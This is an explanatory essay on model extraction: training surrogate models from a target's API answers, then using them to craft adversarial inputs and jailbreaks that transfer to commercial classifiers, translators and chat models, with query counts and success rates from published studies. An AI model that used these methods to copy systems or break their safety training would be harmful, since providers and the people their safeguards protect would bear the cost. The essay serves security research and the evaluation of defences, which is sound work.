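# Building attack surrogates of frontier AI models from API queries

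## Black-box access, surrogate models and what counts as enough queries

Most people who use a frontier AI model send it text through an application programming interface (API) and get text back. The weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, stay on the provider's machines. Security researchers call this black-box access, meaning that an outsider can choose the inputs and read the outputs but can't see anything in between.

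Someone who can see only a model's outputs can still train a second model to answer in much the same way, by sending the first enough prompts and training the second on the answers. The first model is called the target and the second the surrogate. This is a form of model extraction, which means learning a model's behaviour or parameters from its answers. Training one model on another's outputs is also known by the more neutral term distillation, and developers routinely do it for legitimate purposes, such as making a small, cheap version of their own large model.

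Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, divided people who copy a model without permission into thieves and scouts, according to their motives. A thief wants the copy for the work it can do. MITRE's *Extract AI Model*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the usual motives as avoiding the fee for each query and taking intellectual property. Competitors who distil a rival's model are thieves in this sense. A scout uses the copy to find inputs that will make the original misbehave. For a language model, such an input is often a jailbreak, which gets the model to give an answer its safety training should prevent. A copy can be useful to a thief but of little use to a scout, so evidence about one kind of copying doesn't settle much about the other.

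The number of queries that a scout needs depends first of all on how much each answer gives away.

### What an API returns

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

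Temperature is a number that divides the logits before softmax. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Logit | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| no | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| maybe | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

A low temperature concentrates sampling on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it across more tokens. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, but real services are less consistent. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) notes that two versions of GPT-4 gave varying answers even at temperature 0.

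At temperature 1, an API that returns only text gives an outsider one draw per query, probably "yes", which doesn't show how likely "no" was. The outsider can estimate that probability by repeating the query and counting the answers. After 100 repeats, the estimate for "no" still has a standard error of about four percentage points, and reducing that to one point takes around 1,850 repeats. If the API also returns logprobs, the logarithms of the token probabilities, a single query gives −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 for the three tokens. The gaps between these values are exactly the gaps between the logits.

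In an example from OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a model was asked to classify a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra as technology, politics, sports or art. It answered "Art", and the logprobs showed a probability of 97.23% for that token and 1.39% for "Sports". A student model trained on these logprobs would also learn that "Sports" was the target's most likely mistake. Logprobs can also reveal something about a model's architecture, because its logit vectors occupy far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary size suggests.

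Providers decide how much of this to expose. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lists logprobs as an option that is off by default, a temperature between 0 and 2, up to 128 answers per prompt, and a logit bias, which adds a chosen number to a token's logit before sampling. (In the example above, a bias of 1 on "no" would make it as likely as "yes".) Newer models offer fewer of these options. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and logprob settings whenever the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason first, so an extraction method that relied on token probabilities in 2023 could not get them from either model. At Anthropic, a request to Claude Opus 4.8 with a non-default temperature returns an error, and according to *Claude Platform release notes* the same setting can cause one on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026.

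### The attack and its rivals

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025) describes extraction in three phases. The attacker first designs prompts, then sends them to the target and records the answers, and finally trains the surrogate to match the recorded answers as closely as possible. The query budget is the number of requests the attacker makes or can afford.

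An attacker who only wants a copy of the model is finished once the surrogate is built. One who wants to attack the target then searches the surrogate for weaknesses and tries them on the target. This search is the reason to build the surrogate. Because the attacker holds the surrogate's weights, they can compute how each small change to an input shifts the output, and can test any number of candidates without the provider seeing them. RAND's *Model Extraction* compares stolen models to training ranges. MITRE's *AI Attack Staging* describes offline preparation as hard to mitigate. The provider can notice the attacker only while they are collecting answers from the target or when the finished attack arrives.

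The method then depends entirely on transfer, meaning that an attack found on one model also works on another. MITRE's *Black-Box Transfer* says loosely that the attack should carry over if the stand-in models are close enough to the target. The hard part is determining how close they need to be. Angell and colleagues call the transfer of jailbreaks inconsistent and unpredictable, especially against heavily safety-trained models.

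An attacker could also skip the surrogate and work on the target directly, changing an input a little at a time and keeping the changes that help. SC Media's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats* reports, citing the US standards agency's guide, that such evasion attacks can succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. That figure is old and applies to models that return labels or confidence scores, so it is a poor guide to jailbreaking a current language model. It is still a rough benchmark for surrogates. One that takes tens of thousands of queries to train has to offer something the direct route lacks, such as many attacks from one round of collection, or a search that leaves no suspicious prompts in the provider's logs.

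The other alternative is to use an existing pre-trained model, which requires no queries to the target. MITRE's *Create Proxy AI Model* lists this as one of three ways to get a stand-in, alongside training a model on similar data and replicating the target through its API. Developers publish the weights of many capable language models, so anyone can download one and attack it. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) recounts earlier experiments in which an automated system called GCG crafted jailbreaks on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, with no need to copy GPT-4. More than 45% of the jailbreaks worked on GPT-4 and Claude-1, and more than 85% worked on GPT-3.5. Those targets are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about today's models.

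### Capability, fidelity and transfer

"A good copy" can mean at least three things, and each has its own price in queries.

Capability is how well the surrogate does the tasks that the target does. Jagielski and colleagues, who worked with image classifiers, called it task accuracy and defined it as the probability that the surrogate answers a random question correctly. Fidelity is the probability that the surrogate's answer matches the target's, right or wrong. Jagielski and colleagues ranked capability as the easiest goal because the surrogate needn't reproduce the target's mistakes.

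Take a multiple-choice test of ten questions, on which the target gets eight right.

| Model | Questions it gets wrong | Score | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 and 7 | 8 of 10 | – |
| Surrogate A | 1 and 9 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Surrogate B | 3 and 7, with the target's wrong answers | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Surrogate C | none | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Someone who wants to steal the target's capabilities would be happy with A and happier with C. An attacker who studies A to find the target's weaknesses will see that A fails on questions 1 and 9, but the target doesn't fail on those. C has no failures to find. Only B would lead this attacker to the target's own errors, and B has the same test score as A.

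A surrogate's fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues gave a hypothetical attacker every advantage, including the exact training setup, and trained copies of a classifier for small pictures of clothing. The copies differed from the original only because of randomness in training, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the examples. They agreed with the original on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures. (The classifier was about 90% accurate, and two models that accurate must agree on at least 80%.) Agreement dropped to 67.1% on pictures altered to fool the original, which are the ones an attacker cares about most, and to 60.2% on random noise. This was a small classifier from 2019, and the percentages won't carry over to language models. I expect the ordering to carry over, because a surrogate learns from the prompts its maker sent and attacks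 tend to be very different from those prompts.

In general, an attacker cannot achieve perfect fidelity on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some networks differ from one another only on a tiny fraction of inputs, which a copier can find only by chance. If each component of the input takes 256 possible values, as the pixels of an ordinary image do, copying a network built to hide its behaviour in three components requires on the order of 17 million queries, and each additional component multiplies that number by 256.

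The attacker's main goal is transfer, which is the share of attacks working on the surrogate that also work on the target. Fidelity helps with this, and Jagielski and colleagues give that as a main reason to want it. Yet two models can share a weakness without agreeing on much else. Angell and colleagues tested 10,329 jailbreak attempts on 20 open-weight models and measured how similar each pair of models was by checking whether both treated the same harmless prompts as similar to one another. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other. For less similar pairs, it was sometimes a good predictor and sometimes not. So an attacker may get useful transfer from a rather poor copy, or from a model that isn't a copy at all.

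### Why "enough" has no single value

How many queries are enough depends first on the task. In another experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, 250 queries produced a copy with 79% accuracy when the target read house numbers from photographs, but 53% when it sorted pictures into ten kinds of object. Both targets scored above 95%.

The attacker's starting point can matter more than the number of queries. The same 250 queries gave 96% and 88% when the copier also used related pictures that the target had never labelled, which beat the simpler method at 4,000 queries on both tasks. For language models, the starting point is usually a pre-trained open model, which can write, reason and follow instructions before it sees any of the target's answers. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites evidence that knowing the target's design also raises fidelity, though a copier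 can often do without that knowledge.

Richer answers should lower the number of queries needed, as the three-token example suggests, but the effect can be smaller than expected. Jagielski and colleagues copied a large classifier that sorted images into 1,000 categories. Copies trained on only the five highest probabilities did about as well as copies trained on all 1,000. Counting requests can mislead here too, because one request may return a single label, a long essay or 128 different answers.

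Finally, what counts as enough queries depends on the success rate the attacker wants. Angell and colleagues drew ten responses to every jailbreak attempt and counted the attempt as a success if the best of the ten passed a threshold. A prompt that works one time in ten will work at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time. An attacker who can retry freely can therefore use a much weaker surrogate than one who gets a single attempt before the provider closes the account.

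A raw query count is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline, and the right baseline is the surrogate the attacker could have built without querying the target. After about 1.3 million queries, the best copy of the 1,000-category classifier reached 96.2% agreement with the target, counting the five most likely labels for each image. The same network trained on the public labels for the same images, without any queries, reached 95.1%. The queries added 1.1 percentage points of agreement and about half a point of accuracy.

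Angell and colleagues applied the same test to jailbreaks. They trained an open model on a target's answers to harmless prompts and compared attacks made on it before and after that training. The attacks made afterwards transferred better, and that difference is the gain from the queries. Without the "before" measurement, a study can't separate how much of the transfer comes from copying the target and how much comes from using any decent model. The baseline also changes whenever a developer publishes a better open-weight model, so a gain measured in one year may not hold in the next.

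To judge a published extraction, readers need to know which model was the target, what its API returned, how many queries the researchers made, and whether they used the surrogate in an attack. If they did, the attack's success rate should be compared with the rate for an untrained surrogate. If they only built a working copy, the result is evidence about theft, and any conclusion about attacks is a guess.

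## Early attacks on commercial image classifiers and translation services

By 2016, Amazon, Google, BigML and several other companies offered machine learning as an online service. A customer uploaded data, the service trained a model on it, and the customer could then get the model's predictions on new cases. BigML and Google also let customers charge other people for predictions. That business fails if a buyer can copy the model for less than the price of further predictions. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed how cheaply a model could be copied.

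### Copying a model by solving equations

Many of the models on these services were logistic regressions. A logistic regression multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results plus a constant, and turns the total t into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Anyone who sees p can recover t, because t = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to recover it.

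Two queries are enough to copy a logistic regression with a single input x. If the API returns 0.269 for x = 0 and 0.731 for x = 1, the weighted sums behind those probabilities are −1 and +1, so the constant is −1 and the weight is 2. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and at most 113, to copy logistic regressions this way. The number of queries did not depend on how much data the model was trained on.

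Small neural networks have more unknowns and no simple solution, but an approximate version of the method still worked. Copying networks with one hidden layer of 20 units to more than 99.9% agreement took 5,410 queries on average. On Amazon's live service, the researchers copied a digit classifier with 650 queries for 7 cents and an income classifier with 1,485 queries for 15 cents. Copying a credit-scoring decision tree on BigML took 1,150 queries. All three copies agreed with their targets on every input tested. The researchers had trained these targets in their own accounts, so they didn't copy any customer's model.

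The low query counts depended on the API returning precise probabilities. When Tramèr and colleagues rounded these to four or five decimal places, the attack on one common type of model worked as well as before. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, though it still did much better than an attack that used only labels. For the logistic regressions, the standard label-only method needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as the attack that used probabilities.

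The work of Tramèr and colleagues is mostly evidence about theft. They named evading spam and fraud detectors as a possible motive for copying a model but didn't test evasion. They did use a copy to attack privacy, reconstructing the faces of people whose photographs had trained a face-recognition model. An earlier method that queried the target directly needed about 20,600 queries per face. Copying the model took 41,216 queries, about as many as two direct attacks, and they could then reconstruct all 40 faces offline. Copying therefore saved queries only for an attacker who wanted at least three faces.

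### A poor copy that fooled the original

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) wanted a copy of a model only so they could attack the original. They uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to the online service MetaMind, which trained a neural network that read 94.97% of digits correctly. MetaMind's API returned only the predicted digit.

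The researchers then acted as the attacker, starting with either 150 MNIST images that the target had not trained on or 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. They had MetaMind label the images and trained a surrogate on the labels. To choose the next queries, they computed which small change to each image would most affect the surrogate's output, and added the changed images to the set. Such changes push an image towards the border between two digits, where the target's label is most informative. Surrogates trained on random-noise queries had not learned the task.

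After six rounds the surrogates were still mediocre. The one that started from MNIST images classified 81.20% of test digits correctly, and the one that started from trackpad drawings classified 67.00% correctly. The researchers then altered 10,000 test images to fool each surrogate, shifting pixels by up to 30% of the brightness range, which they judged left the digits readable. MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the images made with the more accurate surrogate and 78.72% of those made with the other, a difference of less than 6 points even though the surrogates' accuracy differed by 14.

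Papernot and colleagues also found that a surrogate's accuracy was a poor guide to its value for attack when they targeted a traffic-sign classifier they had trained themselves. Attacks from a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred as well as, or better than, those from two surrogates with 71% accuracy.

### Doubling and reservoir sampling

Each round, this method creates one new image from every image in the set, so the set doubles. An attacker who starts with n images has made n·2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. A set of 100 images grows to 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six.

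Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, slowed the growth of the surrogate's training set with reservoir sampling, which draws a fixed number of items from a list, giving each an equal chance of selection. The set still doubles in each of the first σ rounds, but each later round adds only κ images, each made from a randomly drawn existing one. Starting from n images, the total after ρ rounds is n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). With n = 100, σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 100·8 + 400·7 = 3,600 queries, while plain doubling would require 102,400.

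| Rounds | Queries with doubling | Queries with reservoir sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 800 | 800 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 3,600 |

Reservoir sampling lowered fidelity somewhat. A surrogate of a neural network agreed with its target on 82.9% of test digits with reservoir sampling and 89.3% without it.

The same paper reports attacks on digit readers that the researchers had trained through Amazon's and Google's services. They used two kinds of surrogate, a neural network and a logistic regression, and again worked from labels alone. These are the shares of altered images that the two services misread:

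| Queries | Amazon, neural surrogate | Amazon, logistic surrogate | Google, neural surrogate | Google, logistic surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (reservoir sampling) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Other papers often cite the misclassification rates of 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google after 800 queries. The attack used those queries to train the surrogate, then generated all 10,000 attack images from it without further queries to the target. Both services already misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits.

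It is much less clear how much the queries made the surrogate resemble Amazon's model. According to Amazon's documentation, its service also used logistic regression. Papernot and colleagues separately trained five logistic regressions without any queries, each on a different set of 10,000 labelled digits, and altered images by the same amount. Attacks made on any one of them fooled each of the others more than 94% of the time. The comparison is loose, since none of the five was Amazon's model, but it suggests that almost any logistic regression trained on digits would have worked as a surrogate. The queries saved the attacker the work of collecting and labelling thousands of digits, but they probably added little else. Increasing them from 800 to 6,400 raised the rate at which the logistic surrogate's attacks fooled Amazon's model by only a quarter of a percentage point.

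The rates also depended heavily on how fragile the target was. In the MetaMind paper, Papernot and colleagues trained their own digit classifier on both ordinary and altered images, so that it learned to resist the alterations. Attacks fooled the surrogate 93.55% of the time but fooled this target only 1.31% of the time. Somewhat larger alterations raised the target's rate to 10.3%.

### Why so few queries were enough

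An MNIST image is a 28-by-28 grid of greyscale pixels, or 784 numbers, and there are ten possible labels. The attacks were also untargeted, so any of the nine wrong digits counted as a success. The researchers had supplied the training data themselves, and most of the surrogates started from images in the same collection. Someone attacking a real service would rarely know the target's training data so precisely.

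The traffic-sign classifier sorted colour images, each made up of 3,072 numbers, into 43 classes. Because these inputs were larger, Papernot and colleagues started the surrogates from 500 or 1,000 images. By their formula, six rounds of doubling from those sets take 32,000 and 64,000 queries. At the same 30% alteration, between 64% and 69% of the attacks transferred. The researchers concluded that larger inputs and more complex models both increase the number of queries a surrogate needs.

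### Large general-purpose classifiers

Google also sold a ready-made image classifier, Cloud Vision. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) stresses that Cloud Vision differed from the Google service targeted in the 800-query attack. That service trained a model on whatever the customer uploaded. Google had trained Cloud Vision on large amounts of its own data, and Cloud Vision chose among thousands of labels that Google had not published.

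Surrogates did much worse against classifiers of this size, especially in targeted attacks, where the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack by Liu and colleagues on Clarifai, another commercial image service. Liu's team used several public models trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, to make adversarial images without querying Clarifai for training data. In the targeted attacks, 18% of these images also fooled Clarifai into giving the intended wrong answer.

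In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) reviewed attempts at substitute training, in which an attacker trains a surrogate on the target's answers. They judged that basic substitute training took many queries, had limited success against complex targets, and had worked only for very small datasets.

Ilyas and colleagues attacked the target directly, without a surrogate. They compared its scores for many slightly different versions of an image to estimate which changes would cause a misclassification. They measured how many queries this took on a public ImageNet classifier, limiting each pixel's change to 5% of the brightness range, a sixth of what Papernot and colleagues had allowed.

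| What the target returned | Success rate | Median queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for every class | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Hiding everything except the label multiplied the number of queries needed by more than 200. These counts are also for a single image, whereas the surrogate in the 800-query attack could keep producing images without further queries.

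Combining transfer attacks with query-based search worked better than either alone. Suya and colleagues made attack images on local models, tried them on the target, and used the failures as starting points for a query-based search. On ImageNet, only 3.4% of the targeted attacks transferred directly, but the combined method succeeded almost every time. On two smaller datasets, it cut the average number of queries by more than 75% compared with the best query-only attacks. They also tried retraining the local models on the target's outputs during the attack, which is the extraction step of a surrogate attack, but this was not generally useful.

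Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019), in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, reduced the cost further. They used about ten public ImageNet models together to work out how to change an image, and queried the target mainly to check progress. They repeated a task from Ilyas and colleagues, making Cloud Vision classify a photograph of two skiers as a dog-like animal. Their attack took about 500 queries on average. They estimated that the earlier attack had taken about 20,000, and that the cost per image fell from $26 to $0.60.

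The drop from 20,000 queries to 500 does not measure how many queries it would take to copy Cloud Vision, because Juuti's team never trained a model on its answers. They used off-the-shelf models as surrogates and demonstrated the attack on one photograph. Cloud Vision was also changing. By March 2019, the image that Ilyas and colleagues had published no longer fooled it. Juuti's team needed about 400 queries with changes of up to 5% per pixel in January 2019, and about 500 with changes of up to 10% by May.

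Their tests on public classifiers show why the choice of surrogate matters. One target was the image network VGG16. Adding VGG11, a smaller network from the same family, to the attacker's set of models raised the success rate from 54% to 85% and required no queries.

### Imitating production translators

Among the early targets, machine translation systems are the closest to language models because they take text as input and produce text as output. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) copied translation services trained on private data. They could see only the finished translations, without any probabilities.

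For English to German, Wallace and colleagues sent about 4.5 million sentences, some 641 million characters, to each of the Google, Bing and Systran translation services. At the official prices of the time, translating that much text cost $12,803 at Google and $6,000 at Bing. They estimated that collecting the translations through a free public demo would cost only $10 in computer time, assuming the demo did not limit queries. This would take 6,207 machine-hours, or more than eight months on one machine. For Nepali to English, they used about 2.1 million sentences and copied only Google's service.

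They measured quality with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a reference, usually a human translation. They also measured each imitation's fidelity by using BLEU to compare its translations with its target's. The last two columns of the table give the transfer rates for two kinds of attack.

| Service | BLEU of the service | BLEU of the imitation | BLEU between the two | Transfer, reversed meaning | Transfer, disguised text |
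|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 65.6 | 22.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 67.7 | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 69.0 | 23.0% | 11.0% |

The imitations closely matched their targets. On news text, none scored more than 0.6 points below its target, and on transcribed talks, which they had not trained on, the gap was at most 0.9 points. The Nepali imitation scored 22.0, compared with 22.1 for Google's system.

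The imitation models were less reliable as tools for attack. In the reversed-meaning attack, a small edit to the English changed one word of the German translation to its opposite. This worked on the imitation of Google for 87.5% of sentences, and 22% of those successes also worked on Google itself, or about 19 of every 100 sentences. In the disguised-text attack, an input that looked like nonsense produced an offensive or threatening translation. Closer imitations didn't clearly produce attacks that transferred more often. The imitation of Bing was closer to its target than the imitation of Google was, but its attacks transferred less often. Three services are too few to show a pattern, though.

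Other attacks looked for a single phrase that would cause errors in any input containing it. One such phrase, found using an imitation model, made Bing's translator leave out the end of the text in 76 of 100 test inputs. Such a phrase can justify a large data collection effort because the attacker only has to find it once and can then add it to any sentence.

To measure how much the queries helped, Wallace and colleagues also trained a similar model on a public set of human translations and attacked that instead. Attacks on this model transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, about half the rate for the imitation model. The target's answers clearly helped here, and they seem to have helped more than they did with Amazon's digit reader.

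Experiments on translators that Wallace and colleagues had trained themselves support the same conclusion. Two models trained on identical data from different random starting points scored 62.1 BLEU against each other, while an imitation trained on the target's answers scored 69.7 against the target. An imitation trained on three times as much data from a different field still scored 67.7. Attacks transferred from an imitation to its target 38% of the time, compared with 11.5% between two models trained on separate halves of the data, a figure the researchers called a very rough baseline.

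### What carries over to a frontier language model

The 800-query figure doesn't apply to frontier models. It comes from a task with ten possible answers, where any wrong answer counted as a success, and from a target with no defence against altered images. A jailbreak is more like a targeted attack on a hardened classifier. Solving for the weights requires roughly one equation per unknown, so it has little chance of recovering all the weights of a network with billions of them.

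The 4.5 million sentences are a better starting point, but that figure could be too high or too low. Wallace and colleagues trained their imitations from scratch, and an attacker who starts from an open model should need fewer answers. However, an attacker imitating a chat model may need more, because it answers questions on almost any subject, while their targets did one narrow job. A chat model's refusals also depend on context in a way that a translation doesn't. None of these experiments shows which effect is larger.

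The finding that a copy's quality is only weakly related to its usefulness for attack seems more likely to hold. Most attacks from surrogates that read two-thirds of digits correctly worked, while most attacks from translators nearly as good as Google's failed.

By 2019, the most query-efficient published attacks on large image classifiers combined public models with a few hundred queries per attack, without first copying the target. If the same is true of language models, limits on bulk collection would do little to stop an attacker who wants only a few jailbreaks. These limits would matter more if training on the target's answers improves transfer as much as it did for translation, where it roughly doubled the transfer rate, but only experiments on chat models can show whether it does.

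## Language-model surrogates trained on ordinary prompts

Experiments on chat models now answer part of that question. Unlike someone copying a translator, an attacker copying a chat model wants to break its refusals, which ordinary prompts rarely produce. The attacker therefore has to learn about refusals from a surrogate whose training data contains very few. The earliest of these experiments avoided the problem by copying a single harmless skill.

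### One skill copied from ChatGPT

In *Model Leeching* (2023), Birch, Hackett and colleagues copied ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's ability to answer questions about a short passage. They took 100,000 questions from SQuAD, a public collection of passages with questions and correct answers, and had ChatGPT answer each one in words taken from the passage. API errors and malformed replies made 16,665 answers unusable, leaving 83,335. Collecting the answers took 48 hours and cost $50. They estimated that a commercial labelling service would have charged $3,600.

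They trained six small pre-trained language models on 76,130 of the answers and kept 7,205 for testing. The best surrogate gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT to 73% of the questions. It matched SQuAD's answer 75% of the time and ChatGPT did 74% of the time, so the surrogate was as capable as its target on this one task.

Much of that agreement did not depend on querying ChatGPT. Birch and colleagues also trained the same six models on SQuAD's answers instead of ChatGPT's. The surrogates agreed with ChatGPT more often than these models did, but by no more than 10.49%. The SQuAD-trained version of the best surrogate must therefore have agreed with ChatGPT on at least 62% of the questions.

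Birch and colleagues then used the surrogate to improve an attack that adds a misleading sentence to a passage so that the model gives a wrong answer. The attack, which is not a jailbreak, originally fooled ChatGPT 26% of the time. They generated many variants, kept those that worked best on the surrogate, and sent them to ChatGPT. The success rate rose by 11%, apparently meaning percentage points, which would put it at about 37%.

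Copying ChatGPT probably didn't produce this gain. The selected variants raised the success rate by 26% on the surrogate and by 27% on a model trained only on SQuAD's answers. They seem to have exploited a weakness that small models trained on SQuAD share, regardless of where the answers came from. Birch and colleagues could have settled this by selecting variants with the SQuAD-only model, but they didn't try it. Researchers still use Birch and colleagues' method as a test case, for example in the benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026).

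### Measuring how alike two models are

Angell and colleagues studied jailbreaks directly in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), a machine learning conference paper that previously had a different title. To relate how well jailbreaks transfer between two models to how similar the models are, they needed a way to measure similarity. Counting matching answers works for digits and short phrases, but two chat models almost never write the same paragraph.

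They looked inside the models instead. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents the prompt as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. Prompts that the model treats as similar get vectors that lie close together. Two models can be compared by which prompts lie near one another in each. Comparing their vectors directly would be meaningless, because the lists can differ in length and the same position can stand for different things.

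The measure is called mutual k-nearest neighbours. For every prompt, each model has a list of the k other prompts whose vectors are closest. Let G₁ be the set of all pairs (prompt, neighbour) in the first model and G₂ the same set for the second. The similarity is the number of pairs in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

similarity = |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

Here is an invented example with five prompts and k = 2.

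| Prompt | Two nearest in model 1 | Two nearest in model 2 | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to bake bread | pancakes, sky | pancakes, poem | 1 |
| How to make pancakes | bread, sky | bread, poem | 1 |
| Why the sky is blue | leaves, pancakes | leaves, poem | 1 |
| Why leaves turn red | sky, poem | sky, poem | 2 |
| A poem about autumn | leaves, sky | leaves, pancakes | 1 |

Each model has ten pairs, and six of them appear in both. That makes 10 + 10 − 6 = 14 distinct pairs, so the similarity is 6/14, or about 0.43.

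Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless prompts, k = 100, and vectors from a layer about four-fifths of the way through each model. With these settings, two models with unrelated representations would share about one neighbour in 100 by chance, giving a similarity of about 0.005. The researchers rarely saw values above 0.5 between real models.

Computing this measure requires the internal vectors of both models, so an attacker can't use it on a closed model to check whether a copy is close enough. It may help explain why an attack transferred.

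### What similarity predicts

The study's 20 open-weight models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They form 380 pairs, counting each direction separately. The 10,329 jailbreak attempts combined 33 published strategies with 313 harmful requests. A separate language model scored every response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

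Angell and colleagues called the average score over ten responses a jailbreak's strength, and the highest of the ten its success. Responses varied so much that the scores for nearly one attempt in five spanned the full range from 0 to 1, so a test that draws a single response can easily miss a working jailbreak.

For each pair of models, AUROC measured how well an attempt's strength on the first model predicted its success on the target. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attempt that worked on the target was stronger on the first model than a randomly chosen attempt that failed. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect prediction. All the very similar pairs had high values, while the values for less similar pairs varied widely.

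The relationship was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Only six of the 20 models were that large, and three of those were successive 70-billion-parameter releases of Llama, so this is weak evidence that similarity matters more as models grow. A pair can also have a high AUROC even if very few jailbreaks work on the target, because AUROC measures ranking.

Another difficulty, raised by a listener at a talk by Angell (2026), is that a model would represent harmless prompts in almost the same way before and after safety training, but would refuse harmful requests only afterwards. Angell replied that harmless prompts are the weaker test, which makes a correlation found with them more impressive. That is a reasonable defence of the correlation, but the objection still holds for an attacker, since a copy could closely resemble its target on harmless prompts and differ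 on refusals.

The correlation could have another cause, such as shared training data. To test for this, Angell and colleagues deliberately made models more similar.

### Surrogates trained on 52,000 harmless prompts

They collected a target's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts and trained a model from another family on them, in a single pass through the data. They never used the target's response to a harmful request. They did this for three pairs:

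| Target | Surrogate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion |

Similarity rose in all three pairs, with the largest gain for the Gemma target, from 0.28 to 0.42. That surrogate and its target shared about 44 of each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours before training and about 59 after. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Training a model on answers from a larger member of its own family had almost no effect, probably because the two were already alike.

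Angell and colleagues then measured transfer, first with the 10,329 existing attempts and then with new ones made against each surrogate. In both tests, transfer increased for every pair and at every strength threshold they tried. Angell described the gain from the new attempts as marginal for the smallest models, "almost like a 50% increase" for larger ones, and greater still as the models grew further. These are relative increases, so a 50% increase could mean going from 10% to 15% or from 40% to 60%.

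An example from the talk suggests how harmless answers could help. One kind of jailbreak worked very well on the original Qwen surrogate but poorly on its Llama target. After training, the surrogate resisted it much more often, as the target did. An attacker using the trained surrogate would have discarded those attempts instead of trying them on the target. Other parts of the training may have contributed, and Angell cautioned against drawing large conclusions from one example.

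Training on 52,000 prompts was enough to improve transfer for these three pairs, but the researchers did not vary the number of prompts, so their result doesn't establish a minimum. Similarity rose steeply at the start of training and levelled off well before the end, so fewer prompts might have worked nearly as well. This is weak evidence, because transfer didn't closely follow similarity during training.

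Angell and colleagues also didn't test a surrogate trained on a third model's answers to the same prompts, so some of the improvement after training may have come from the additional training itself rather than from imitating the target model.

Even so, 52,000 is a little over 1% of the 4.5 million sentences that Wallace and colleagues used to copy each translation service. The surrogates started from pre-trained models and only had to become somewhat better tools for attack, which is easier than matching the target's quality.

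### From 1,000 prompts to 20,000 on commercial models

An earlier study, *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring*, did vary the number of prompts and targeted commercial models. Mu, He and colleagues (2024) trained an open model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's or GPT-4o mini's answers to either 1,000 or 20,000 general-purpose prompts. A safety classifier rated fewer than 1% of the prompts harmful.

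They ran two automated jailbreak methods, called A and B, on each surrogate and sent the target three of the resulting prompts for every harmful request. A request counted as a success if any of the three produced a harmful answer. They tested 50 requests from a standard list and 60 from a second list that was more specific and realistic. The "no queries" column gives the results for the same open model without the extra training.

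| Target and list | Method | No queries | 1,000 prompts | 20,000 prompts |
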